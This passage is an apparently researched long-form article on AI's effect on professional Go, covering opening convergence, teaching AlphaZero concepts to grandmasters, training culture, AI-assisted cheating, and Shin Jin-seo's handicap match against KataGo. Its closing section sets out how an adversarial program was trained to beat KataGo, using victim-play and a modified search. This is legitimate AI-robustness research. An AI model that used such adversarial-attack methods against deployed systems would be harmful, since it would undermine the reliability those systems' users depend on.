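This narrowing is compatible with the rise in novelty. Twenty patterns in each of four corners give 160,000 combinations, even without counting different move orders, while Shin and colleagues' data contain roughly 98,000 games. Professionals could therefore use the same few patterns in every corner and still reach new board positions almost every time. Many of the patterns also had not appeared in recorded games before players adopted them, which would have raised the Novelty Index.

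If the new patterns really are better, players who understand them should converge on them too, so convergence doesn't prove that players copied without understanding. Choi and colleagues report that the new patterns are more balanced than the old ones, meaning that neither side loses much win rate by playing them, although this finding again relies on a program's evaluations.

The strongest players converged most. In 2021 the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns started by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those started by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that the best players can work out for themselves why a program's pattern is good and how to continue after it. The best players may also converge more because they spend more time studying with the programs and have more to lose from an outdated opening.

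A longer record gives a different picture. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024. He looked mainly at the first two moves and measured their variety with Shannon diversity,

$$^{1}D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of games that begin with opening $i$. Two equally popular openings give a diversity of 2. If one of them has 90% of the games, the diversity falls to about 1.4.

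By this measure, variety was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and it rose moderately after the programs arrived. The mix of openings changed abruptly in 2018, but within a few years the yearly changes were back to their earlier size. Moves 3 to 5 followed a similar pattern. Beheim calls the programs' effect modest and short-lived, far smaller than the change in the early 1930s, when young Japanese professionals abandoned openings that had dominated for centuries.

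Beheim measured something different from Choi's team. The first two moves usually show only which corner points the players take, and the programs mostly chose the same ones as humans. Programs that had never seen a human game settled on many of the openings that people had developed over centuries. The fighting inside the corners changed, but a count of the first two moves can't show that. Beheim also mapped the first 50 moves of each game and found no new clusters after 2016, but the clusters depend mainly on the first three moves, so a new corner pattern would be hard to see there too.

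His longer record weakens the claim that AI alone made Go uniform. Variety in the first moves had been falling since the 1980s, as small national groups of players merged into a few large international ones. But that slow trend can't explain Choi and colleagues' result, because concentration in the corners stayed flat from 2003 and then jumped within a few years of the first programs.

Brinkmann and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, cite research that replayed 300 years of human games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The program increasingly chose the same moves as the players, and agreement has climbed steeply since 2017. They suggest that people copy the programs' solutions and then keep using them among themselves. A single agreement rate is not informative in the way this rise is. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go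 players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, matches AI's choice more than 37% of the time. In Shin and colleagues' data, most of which dates from before AlphaGo, professionals matched KataGo on about 40% of their opening moves. The figures aren't directly comparable, since early moves are easier to match and the programs may differ, but a 37% match rate clearly doesn't prove copying.

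### Teaching grandmasters a program's ideas

Top players have yet to deduce the general principles behind the programs' moves, according to Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor at Myongji University quoted in *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*. In chess, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such principles from DeepMind's AlphaZero and teach them directly, as described in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero learned chess by the same method that AlphaGo Zero used for Go.

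Before AlphaZero's network picks a move, it turns the position into a long list of numbers. The team assumed that a concept, such as gaining space or restricting an enemy piece, corresponds to a direction among those numbers. To find one, they took a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a line that it rejected, and looked for a vector that separates them:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

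Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's internal numbers at step $t$ of the preferred and rejected lines, and $v$ is the concept. Keeping the sum of the absolute values of $v$ small forces most of its entries to zero, which removes irrelevant detail. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The team searched only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve something difficult.

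Most of the vectors were useless, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first trained an earlier, weaker version of the network on positions that showed each concept, then tested it on others. Dropping the concepts it failed to learn removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only concepts that they could reconstruct better from positions in AlphaZero's own games than from positions in human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. Fewer than 20 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

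Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculation, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

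The team's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the scores as percentages, without identifying which grandmaster got which result. The totals were 36 or 48 puzzles over three equal phases, so each percentage is based on 12 or 16 puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
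| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24. Nearly half of that gain came from one player who had solved none at first, while another gained only one puzzle. If the puzzles were independent and equally difficult, chance alone would produce a difference this large only a few times in a hundred.

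But the new puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so we can't tell whether the grandmasters learned a concept, benefited from practice, or learned what sort of answer the researchers wanted. After seeing a dozen solutions, a grandmaster would know that AlphaZero often plays a quiet or surprising move, and could guess accordingly. The study also didn't check whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas later or won more games with them.

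The scoring may have hidden some learning, because in the last phase the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, which counted as wrong. The researchers suspect they did this out of habit, and also note that humans prefer safer or simpler positions because they have limited time and energy. A grandmaster could understand the program's plan and still reasonably choose another move.

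The puzzles on one concept, improving the player's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, show more clearly what learning an idea might look like. In an early puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's position, then retreated the bishop to its proper square. The grandmaster had moved it straight there. After seeing the line, the grandmaster explained why the provoked pawn would become a target. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept in the first phase and two of the four new ones. In one of those two, a bishop move drives a rook to a passive square before White starts play on the other side of the board. The positions were different, so memorising the earlier answers wouldn't have helped.

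Another concept, putting space ahead of material, didn't transfer. A grandmaster found the right move in an early puzzle but missed the one in a later puzzle, rejecting AlphaZero's pawn advance because of a reply that AlphaZero evaluated as harmless.

Schut and colleagues call their human study preliminary and its result a proof of concept, which is about right. The study suggests that top experts can learn unfamiliar plans from well-chosen examples, without anyone explaining the principle. Go research has had no such test, since its evidence comes from games, and nobody recorded how the players prepared for them. KataGo's networks are public, so researchers could give Go professionals new positions built around a single idea and give a comparison group only ordinary puzzles.

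## How has studying and competing changed?

Professional Go players now do most of their studying alone with KataGo. They used to learn mainly from stronger players and from one another. Players say studying this way has opened strong training to anyone with a computer, but has also emptied study groups, made openings look alike and tempted pupils to accept answers they don't understand. In tournaments players must still find every move themselves, and South Korea has punished people who got help, one of them in a criminal court.

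### Studying with KataGo

Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, opens KataGo every morning. A blue spot on the screen marks the move that KataGo rates best. Shin follows these spots and rearranges the stones to work out why each move is good. Before a match, he spends most of his waking hours studying this way, which he calls "almost like an ascetic practice." Michelle Kim described his routine in a feature for MIT Technology Review, which also appears in Griffin (2026) as *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*.

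Many professionals also review their own games with the program. Suppose a player loads a game they have just lost and sees that their predicted score dropped by five points at move 87, where KataGo recommended a move on the other side of the board. The player goes back to the move they played, looks at KataGo's reply, and tries better follow-ups until it is clear whether the move itself was wrong or only what came after it.

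An official of the Korea Baduk Association, which runs professional Go in South Korea, told the daily Segye Ilbo that before superhuman programs, the best way to study was to play a professional and then review the game together. The professional could explain what the pupil had misjudged, but might be mistaken. KataGo is much more reliable in ordinary positions, but it gives only a better move, some numbers and a likely continuation.

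Players also rehearse with the programs. Lee Sedol said in September 2026 that players used to rest or look through game records the day before a game, but now practise against AI until just before it starts (Jang, 2026, *AI Has Advanced Since AlphaGo*). The rehearsal can be very specific. In July 2026, Shin played KataGo, starting with two handicap stones. He told Seoul Shinmun (*Shintelligence Indeed!*, 2026) that he had practised against the corner opening KataGo used. He had noticed that KataGo seemed to continue in much the same way whenever he answered in the opposite corner, so he played his first move of the third game there.

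Players follow a program's line until they can no longer keep up with it, and a fight often breaks out when they leave it. The association's official thinks this is one reason professional games now contain more fighting in the centre of the board. The limit on how far players can follow a program also fits the finding that professionals' measured gains fade after about move 50.

### Looking for the reason behind a move

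Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest women in the game, learned Go from her father, also a professional. When AI programs arrived, she says, "I needed time to abandon everything I had learned before." For her, learning from KataGo is "less about rationally thinking through each move" than about developing an intuition. An intuition that a player can't put into words may be all she needs during a game, but it is hard to check or teach to a pupil.

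Shin also wants to know the reasons. "I constantly think about why AI chose a move," he says. A player can look for them by changing the position. If the blue spot jumps elsewhere when the player takes away one nearby stone, that stone is probably part of the reason for the move. If the player tries the natural human move instead, KataGo's reply may show what is wrong with it. These tests work much better when the reason is local than when a move depends on several parts of the board at once.

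Nobody has measured how much of the AI's play humans understand, so estimates are a matter of opinion. Lee Sedol says that someone who understands about three of every ten AI moves can be a top-ranked player. Nicholas Tomlin, a computer scientist who has studied the concepts inside AlphaGo Zero, likewise thinks that players have picked up "probably only a small portion" of what they could learn from such programs.

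### Study groups, pupils and style

Players have gradually stopped meeting to study Go together, according to the association's official, and Sosohoe, a long-established study group for professionals, has lost its base. Some of the older culture had disappeared before the programs came. Kyunghyang Shinmun, another Korean daily, reports that young players used to live with a professional as disciples and learned manners along with moves. Later they trained at dojos, schools run by well-known players. Now they can study without a teacher.

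Ryu Dong-wan, a 4-dan professional, runs a dojo in Seoul where about 30 students aged 11 to 19 train to become professionals. They use AI alongside practice games, and he finds it very convenient for reviews. But he told the paper in May 2026 that a program gives the answer so quickly and easily that children "can lose the power to think for themselves." He fears that a child who relies on AI before forming a basic understanding and a style will be able to solve only familiar problems.

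The young players in the same article seem more cautious about AI than Ryu's worry would suggest. Shin Da-bin, who is 17 and has studied Go for 14 years, treats AI as a model answer that people can't fully understand, and thinks understanding and applying concepts matters more. Kim Jeong-hyeon, the 10-year-old winner of the junior division at last year's world youth championship, uses it briefly to prepare openings before a tournament and hardly at all otherwise. These two examples don't refute Ryu. Neither does the finding that younger professionals improved most up to 2019, because those players had learned the game before strong programs were available. The children who grew up with KataGo are only now reaching professional age, and nobody seems to have compared those who rely on it heavily with those who don't.

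The most noticeable complaint among fans is that games look too similar. The Chinese champion Ke Jie said in 2021 that the endlessly repeated openings were "very tiring and painful to watch." Many players say that the first 50 moves of a game are often identical to what a program would play. But a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League found that players matched the program's move just 28.5% of the time on average, and even Shin did so for only a little over a third of his moves. Both can be right if the league counted whole games, because two players who copy their first 30 moves and improvise the next 200 will have a low match rate, but their openings will still look alike.

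Shin described his change of style with little regret at an anniversary event in April 2026, Asia Today reported. He said he used to be a fighting player, but then he saw programs aiming only to win, found their play surprisingly creative, and tried to become more like them. But he said players shouldn't throw away their own style to resemble AI. Lee Sedol thinks the period of plain imitation may be ending. He says that after years of studying the programs, players understand them much better and have begun to play a human kind of Go again. He gave no examples, and one could easily say the same of any small departure from the blue spot.

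### Why Lee Sedol stopped playing

Lee retired in 2019 at 36, after 25 years as a professional. Business Insider reported that he told the Yonhap news agency AI had made him realise "I'm not at the top even if I become the number one," because there was now "an entity that cannot be defeated." In 2024 he gave the New York Times a slightly different reason, saying he no longer enjoyed the game. According to Asia Economy's *Lee Sedol*, which summarises that interview, he said people used to be in awe of originality, but much of that had vanished.

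Lee connects the two in the 2026 feature. He had learned Go as an art and had seen his job as finding new techniques and showing them to fans. "But if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art," he says. Losing the role of inventor, which not every champion needs, seems to explain his decision better than defeat alone. Chess champions went on playing for decades after computers passed them, and Ke Jie and Shin both carried on.

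Lee has since become much more positive about the programs as teachers. In March 2026, at Seoul National University, he called their play since 2020 "close to a god" and said he couldn't bring himself to question their moves. He also discussed the move in his one win against AlphaGo that many people remember as a triumph of human creativity. Kim Im-hun reports in *Lee Sedol: AI's Go Has Reached the Realm of the Gods* (2026) that Lee said he would never have played it against a person. He said he knew it went against his own principles and played it only to trigger a bug.

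At a discussion with DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in April, Lee said that AlphaGo had made him feel like a frog in a well, meaning someone who mistakes a small world for the whole one. But he warned that people could lose the initiative in thinking to AI, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *Don't Let AI Take the Initiative in Thinking* (2026).

### Players without a strong teacher

For decades, the best training in Go meant studying under top male players, and the most competitive practice took place in male circles that women found hard to enter. The Go professor Nam Chi-hyung says that AI has made women's training conditions much better. In 2022, Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin. In 2024, Kim Chae-young won the Korean league's postseason playoffs as the only woman in the field. For Kim, part of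 the benefit of AI was psychological. The strongest men had seemed invincible to her until she analysed their games and saw their mistakes.

Two players' successes can't show that AI caused a general rise, since both might have done as well without it. In a forum thread about the feature, a chess player also objected that the gap between men and women in chess has not shrunk, although chess engines are just as available. Another participant guessed that Go had already been less open to women, especially at the top, where pupils traditionally lived in a master's house. If so, free programs removed a larger obstacle in Go than in chess. That explanation is plausible, but neither participant offered data.

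People also disagree about whether AI has brought strong and weak players closer together. The 2026 feature claims that it has, by helping everyone perfect their openings. Lee Sedol argued in a July lecture, covered in Seoul Shinmun's *Top Players Use AI Well* (2026), that the gap has widened because the best players get more out of the programs. By September he was comparing the difference between himself and Shin to that between heaven and earth, and said he would now need handicap stones against him, though his seven years of retirement must account for some of that difference.

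Choi and colleagues measured a slight narrowing, but only in the opening and up to 2019. Both sides could therefore be right. If everyone knows good openings, the middle game decides more games, and a player who understands the programs' moves has an advantage there over one who has only memorised them.

### Keeping programs out of tournaments

Since anyone can run a superhuman program, a tournament measures human skill only if the players have no access to one. The Korea Baduk Association forbids outside advice during official games. Players broke that rule in two cases from 2020, one at the board and one online.

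In January 2020 a competitor in the tournament that admits new professionals wore a hidden camera and filmed the board during his game. A helper in a nearby internet café received the pictures and entered the position into a Go program. The Seoul Eastern District Court sentenced the competitor to 120 hours of community service and one year in prison with two years' probation, as Lee reports in *Eastern District Court Sentences Baduk Player to 1 Year Imprisonment*. The probation apparently means that he stayed out of prison.

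The other case is the online match of 29 September 2020 that Shin, Kim and Kim analysed. The 13-year-old professional admitted using a program after her opponent complained. The association banned her for one year that November, according to *Go player cheated using AI* (Park, 2020). The physicist Jaeup Kim writes in the forum thread *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go* that many people thought this too lenient. He believes that her age influenced the decision, and interprets the association's announcement to mean that the standard ban will be three years in future cases.

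Statistics can support a suspicion of cheating but rarely prove it by themselves. Her average loss per move in that match was less than half her usual one, but someone who cheats less often is much harder to catch. A player who consults a program for only two of 50 moves, and saves five percentage points of win rate each time, lowers their average loss per move by just 0.2 points.

Honest players have also learned to open like the programs, so a very accurate opening is no longer suspicious in itself. In December 2022 the Chinese professional Li Xuanhao beat Shin with solid, machine-like play, and a fellow professional, Yang Dingxin, suggested that Li had received help. Asia Economy's *Did the Chinese Player Who Defeated Shin Jinseo Use 'AI Tricks'?* describes the controversy but gives no proof of cheating. An innocent player who has studied very well could find it almost impossible to clear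 his name with only the game record as evidence.

### Do people still take up the game?

Top players can still earn a lot of money. By November 2022, Shin had earned about 1.42 billion won in prizes that year, roughly a million US dollars and more than his closest rivals combined. His three games against KataGo in July 2026 earned him 250 million won in fees and prize money, plus a car. These earnings show that sponsors still pay to see people play, even against a machine, though one player's income isn't evidence of how ordinary professionals live.

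Spectators seem to prefer human players. Park Jeong-sang, a professional and commentator, says that games between programs are too complex for fans to follow and too flawless to be exciting. The public also takes part in events such as a Seoul festival described in Segye Ilbo's *A Hundred Seoul Citizens Take On AI* (2026), where 100 residents and foreign visitors played against a program with five handicap stones. At important moments they voted with hand-held signs for a "human spot" to set against the program's blue spot, and the program eventually resigned.

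None of this shows how many people play Go or how many children still try to become professionals. Ryu's 30 pupils show that some do, but one dojo isn't enough to establish a trend. Yearly counts of candidates for the professional entrance tournament since 2010, and regular surveys of how many adults play, would be much better evidence. Even a clear decline wouldn't show that the programs caused it, since Go also competes with video games and other entertainment on children's phones.

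## How far behind the machine are the best players now?

The best human player is about two handicap stones weaker than KataGo, judging by a match in July 2026. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, began each of three games with two extra stones, a lead of about 18.5 points, and won two of them. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, and the gap is probably wider for other players. It is harder to tell whether humans are catching up, because the programs have improved too.

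### Stones and points

Games without a handicap show little about the size of the gap, because the program nearly always wins. Ratings usually follow the Elo formula, in which a player 400 points stronger wins about ten games for every one they lose. AlphaGo, playing online as Master, won 60 games in a row against professionals, so by this formula it was very probably at least 500 points stronger than them. But a program 1,000 or even 3,000 points stronger would usually have won all 60 too.

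A handicap avoids this problem. The weaker player starts with extra stones, and the number needed for both sides to win about equally often measures the gap.

Stones convert roughly into points. In an even game in South Korea, White gets 6.5 points of komi, because moving first is worth about that much. The difference between Black moving first and White moving first is therefore about 13 points, which is also the value of one extra move. If Black has one stone on the board and White is to move, the position is an ordinary game without komi, and Black leads by 6.5 points. Every further stone adds about 13, so with $n$ stones

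$$\text{lead} \approx 6.5 + 13\,(n-1)$$

A two-stone handicap gives a lead of 19.5 points, close to the 18.5 that the programs estimated for Shin. A third stone raises the lead to about 32 points, and six stones would raise it to about 70. The rule is crude, but it shows how much a single stone matters between strong players.

### The terms of the match

The Korea Baduk Association organised the series for the tenth anniversary of Lee Sedol's match against AlphaGo, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Lee played without a handicap, but Shin chose a two-stone handicap. He told reporters that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" and that three stones would give him the advantage, according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

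Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds for every move. The Go server Tygem ran KataGo on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the program could consider 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If these are visits, the usual measure of KataGo's search, that is about six times the amount of search at which Wang and colleagues rated KataGo much stronger than the best humans.

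The organisers also made a real concession to Shin by stopping KataGo's computing while he was thinking, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *Korean Player Shin Jin-seo Defeats the AI KataGo* (2026). The second game lasted about four hours and 50 minutes, of which KataGo used at most 48 minutes. If it had also computed on Shin's time, it would have had about six times as long, although it would have spent much of the extra time on moves he didn't play.

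### Game one: a month of preparation undone

Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect his 18 points until the end. KataGo's second move spoiled the plan. A human would usually have approached Black's stone in the upper right corner or extended along the right side, but KataGo approached from an unusual distance of three spaces. Shin thought the move might have lost White about a point. He said it also made his month of preparation useless, and he never got to play the game he wanted.

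Shin kept part of his lead into the middle game, when a fight broke out along the lower side. Around move 103 he tried to split White's stones in the centre from those below, and the win rate favoured White for the first time. KataGo then played on the second line, at the weak point of Black's lower right corner, and captured five stones. The capture was worth at least ten points to White under Korean counting, which gives one point for each captured stone and one for each intersection those stones had occupied. Shin started a ko along the top, a fight in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone, but fell further behind. He resigned after 245 moves, 28.8 points down, with an hour and 50 minutes left on his clock.

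### Game two: making the board smaller

Shin had hoped to win all three games, but after the first he thought even one win would be hard. The Taiwanese news site NOWnews quotes him as saying his composure had almost collapsed and that giving up his own fighting style was very painful.

In the second game, Shin found a better way to keep things simple. When KataGo invaded the lower right corner at the 3-3 point, he chose one of the longest standard sequences players have learned from AI. The two sides played 53 moves in about five minutes and settled roughly a quarter of the board, according to IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. A single wrong move in such a sequence can ruin a position, but Shin knew it by heart. Without having to find any new moves, he had settled an area where KataGo might have outplayed him later.

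Shin's lead still shrank, and by move 160 he was only six points ahead. He then cut through White's large group in the centre and started a fight, which he had promised to avoid. Korea JoongAng Daily gives the cut as move 102, but two Korean papers give it as move 160, which fits the reported course of the game better. Shin said he had checked his clock first and would not have cut if he had been short of time. His estimated chance of winning dropped to 89% during KataGo's counterattack, and he briefly thought he would lose. He won by 4.5 points after 290 moves.

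### Game three: no big fight at all

KataGo opened the last game on a 3-4 point instead of the 4-4 point it had played before. Shin took two minutes and 25 seconds to reply. He had practised against this opening, but he told Kyunghyang Shinmun, in *Shin's First Move Took 2 Minutes 25 Seconds*, that he deliberately avoided the line that had given him high win rates in practice because he wanted to try a new path. He answered in the usual corner but on a different point, and he liked his position after the opening.

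After that he played calmly for territory. In a skirmish in the upper right he knowingly accepted a small loss to keep the position simple, which impressed the commentator Park Jeong-sang, according to Segye Ilbo. By about move 80 he had built a large framework from the top edge into the centre. He then counted the score repeatedly, because he had lost game one after reaching a 99% win rate and had nearly done the same in game two. He won by 11.5 points after 221 moves. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that his win rate never fell below 99%, while The Korea Times says 95%, perhaps because they relied on different programs.

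Shin did all this with ordinary play. He doesn't seem to have tried the ring-shaped trap that Kellin Pelrine had used to beat KataGo without a handicap.

### How many points he lost

White moves first in a handicap game, so Shin made 122, 145 and 110 moves in the three games. The lead shrank as follows:

| | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead at the start | 18.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Lead at the end | −28.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
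| Points lost | 47.3 | 14 | 7 |
| Points lost per move by Shin | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

These figures are net, so if Shin loses three points in a stretch of play and KataGo loses one, the lead shrinks by two. Much of the loss in game one came after Shin was behind and had to gamble, so the first column overstates how badly he played.

The average for game two also combines two very different rates of loss. Shin's lead fell from 18.5 points to 6 before the cut, which Asia Today says raised it to 8, and he lost only 3.5 points over the remaining 130 moves. If he lost nothing during the long corner sequence, he lost all 12.5 points in the 53 moves he made between the end of that sequence and the cut, about 0.24 a move. At that rate, he would have lost about six points over 26 more moves in an open position, more than his final margin. The memorised sequence may therefore have won him the game.

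Shin lost three games by an average of about 23 points, more than the handicap was worth, but the median loss was 14 points. A gap of two stones fits both numbers reasonably well.

### Why 99% was too high

KataGo calculates its win rate as if two strong programs were playing. A lead of 18.5 points is overwhelming for a program that loses almost nothing per move, but a person who loses a tenth of a point per move gives up 13 points over 130 moves, which leaves a lead of five or six. One misread corner is then enough to lose the game, as happened in game one.

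The results also cast doubt on the 99% figure. If Shin had a 99% chance of winning each game, he would have had only about a 3% chance of losing any of the three. He had also said beforehand that he had never beaten a similarly strong program with two stones in practice games.

The win rate also depends on how unsettled the position is. When Shin cut White's group in game two, his lead grew by two points, but his win rate fell from 99% to 98% and dropped further as the fight went on. An eight-point lead in the middle of a fight can be less safe than a six-point lead on a quiet board. This is why Shin accepted small losses in game three, so the points he lost there partly reflect sensible choices rather than mistakes.

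### What two wins out of three prove

IBTimes Australia left the handicap out of its headlines on both of Shin's wins, and Kyunghyang Shinmun announced in its headline on the second game that he had surpassed AI. The articles do explain the two-stone handicap. Subtracting its value from Shin's winning margins puts KataGo 14 points ahead in game two and seven ahead in game three, and professionals often resign when they are that far behind.

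Shin was more cautious. He said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, and he didn't think his wins compared with Lee Sedol's single win without a handicap. His caution is justified, because the match result is consistent with very different chances of winning each game. A player with a 25% chance would still win at least two out of three about 16% of the time, and a player with a 90% chance would lose at least one about 27% of the time.

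A handicap match also tests something slightly different from an even game, because Shin could win by defending a lead. He told Kyunghyang Shinmun that this would hardly work in an even game, where he would have to go back to fighting and create complications. KataGo gained the most against him in that kind of play, so his two wins don't show that he would lose an even game by only seven or 14 points.

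Shin also thought that KataGo's perfection was a weakness, because it doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. He has a point, since a strong human who gives stones to a weaker player usually wins by setting traps. KataGo's search assumes that the opponent will reply about as well as it would, so it gives little value to a trick that only a person would fall for. A program that exploited typical human mistakes might be able to give Shin more than two stones. But the strange second move in game one had much the same effect as a trick, whatever the reason for it.

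### Earlier games and ratings

Before AlphaGo, the best programs needed a four-stone handicap to beat top professionals. If the best professional now needs a two-stone handicap against KataGo, programs have gained about six stones on professionals.

Little reliable evidence exists for the years in between. In December 2019 Lee Sedol played his farewell match against HanDol, a program by the South Korean company NHN. He took two stones in the first and third games, winning the first after the program blundered and losing the third. But he had to give HanDol 7.5 points of komi, so his starting advantage was much smaller than Shin's.

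Asia Today reports that professionals had lost to KataGo with three-stone handicaps, and some with four. Kyunghyang Shinmun describes KataGo as dominant in two-stone games. Neither paper gives names, scores or time limits. After these three games, a six-stone handicap, worth 70 points, seems far more than Shin needs, though The Korea Times reports that some analysts thought before the match that he might need it.

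The games that professionals lost with three or four stones don't contradict Shin's result if they were quick practice games or if those professionals were much weaker than he is. Shin needed his five hours, and he is well ahead of other humans. In the November 2026 Korean ranking, he had 10,474 points and the second-placed player had 9,931, according to Park Sang-wook's *Shin Jin-seo, No. 1 for 83 Months in a Row*. Many other professionals would probably need a third stone.

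No reliable rating covers both humans and programs. The Korean ranking compares only people, and the programs' ratings come mostly from games against other programs. Asia Today names KataGo and the Chinese programs Fine Art and Golaxy as the strongest, so the best program could be slightly further ahead of humans than KataGo is.

### Has the gap narrowed?

The Busan daily Busan Ilbo quotes Shin as saying that he had not beaten AI but was convinced he had narrowed the gap. The Korea Times, however, writes that the gap between top players and top programs has kept widening since 2016. Shin said that KataGo had become much stronger since 2020 and that he had become world number one by studying it.

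Park Jeong-sang argued that humans would have struggled even with a three-stone handicap if they had not learned from AI over the past ten years. If he is right, that training has been worth more than one stone, or over 13 points. Researchers have measured a much smaller improvement. On the rough conversion given earlier, the gain Shin and colleagues found up to 2021 is one or two points of territory over the first 60 moves, about a tenth of a stone.

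Park could still be right, because studying with KataGo may help much more against KataGo than against other people. In game two, Shin used a long sequence from AI study to settle a quarter of the board before the difficult part of the game began. He also spent months studying the program's habits. This preparation would have little effect on an average of professional opening moves. But if it explains Shin's wins, he may have learned how to hold a lead against KataGo without becoming a whole stone stronger at Go.

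As KataGo gets closer to perfect play, each improvement can gain it fewer extra points against a human. The newest KataGo could beat a 2020 version almost every time, yet Shin could need only a slightly larger handicap against the newer one. The gap between humans and KataGo could then seem steady in handicap stones while growing in ratings.

To separate the two trends, Shin would have to play an old and a new KataGo with the same handicap, hardware and time limits. Nobody seems to have arranged this, or any other official match between a professional and a leading program, from July to early November 2026. The five-stone game that members of the public won at the Seoul festival is weak evidence of how far the best players are behind. After his win, Shin was reluctant to discuss whether a rematch should use a different handicap.

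## How can a weak program beat a superhuman one?

A program that plays Go like a beginner can beat KataGo if it is trained only to do that. Wang and colleagues, mostly at MIT, UC Berkeley and the AI safety organisation FAR AI, trained two such programs in 2022 and 2023. One won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, which many Go players dismissed as a trick with the scoring rules. The other won by capturing a large ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones. It won 973 of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo far stronger than any human.

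The project grew out of a single board position that team member Michael Dennis constructed and KataGo handled badly. The paper shows a position of this kind, in which Black has several separate columns of stones next to a large white group. Black can always win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two columns, Black connects those two at once, and otherwise Black connects any two that are still apart. Once all the columns are connected, they enclose the white group and Black can capture it. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the time.

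Such a position matters only if an opponent can bring it about. KataGo chooses half the moves in every game, and an attacker has to steer it there using only legal moves.

### What the attacker may do

As in ordinary Go, the attacker can only place a stone or pass on its turn. It can't otherwise alter the board or the information that KataGo receives. Most earlier attacks on programs of this type did alter that information. Wang and colleagues mention one attack on KataGo in which researchers inserted two odd moves into the record of recent moves that the network takes as input.

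Outside the game, the attacker may give a copy of KataGo's network any position and read the probabilities for KataGo's next move. It can't see the network's weights, the numbers set by training. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access. KataGo's weights are free to download, so the team gave up information that a real attacker would have. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023), the team's account for general readers, points out that anyone can sample moves this way from a publicly available Go program.

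The copy is also frozen, so its network doesn't change however many games it loses to the adversary, whereas a person who lost twice to the same trick would start to watch for it.

Beating KataGo does not by itself count as an attack, because someone with enough computing power could simply train a stronger Go program. The team therefore tracked how much computing power the adversary needed. It also checked whether the adversary lost to players that KataGo would beat, since a program that was simply stronger would not lose to them.

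### Training for one opponent

KataGo learned by playing itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained their adversary by having it play against frozen versions of KataGo, a method they called victim-play. The adversary learned only from positions where it was to move, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. Its small network started from random weights and needed about a fiftieth as much computation per position as the strongest KataGo network it trained against.

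The tree search had to change as well. When KataGo looks ahead, it assumes that its opponent chooses moves with the same network as its own. That assumption is correct in self-play and wrong here. The adversary's search picks the next move to examine like this:

$$
\text{next} = \begin{cases} \text{the move } c \text{ with the highest } \mathrm{PUCT}(c) & \text{on the adversary's turn} \\[2ex] \text{a move drawn at random from } P_{\text{victim}} & \text{on KataGo's turn} \end{cases}
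$$

On its own turns, the adversary uses PUCT, the formula that guides KataGo's search, but takes the probabilities and evaluations from its own network. On KataGo's turns, it samples a reply from the frozen copy's move probabilities, $P_{\text{victim}}$.

Suppose, for example, that a trap fails against exactly one reply. An ordinary search would soon concentrate on that reply and give the trap a low value. But if KataGo's network gives the reply a probability of 3%, the adversary's search follows it in only about three of every 100 passes, so the trap keeps a high value.

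This model of KataGo is exact only when KataGo plays without search. The team also tried running KataGo's full search at each KataGo turn inside the adversary's search. Against KataGo with 4,096 visits, this could require up to 600 × 4,096, or about 2.5 million, extra visits per adversary move. The first model, which needs less computation, was good enough for nearly all the results.

A network with random weights loses almost every game to KataGo and learns little from constant defeat. In the longer of the two training runs, the team therefore started the adversary against a very early KataGo network and moved it on to a stronger one whenever it won more than half its games. Once the adversary had reached the strongest network, the team increased KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits, now requiring a 75% win rate before most steps. The team could start with weak opponents because KataGo's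 developers publish the networks from its whole training history. An attacker with only a program's latest version would probably find the start of training much harder.

### Getting KataGo to pass

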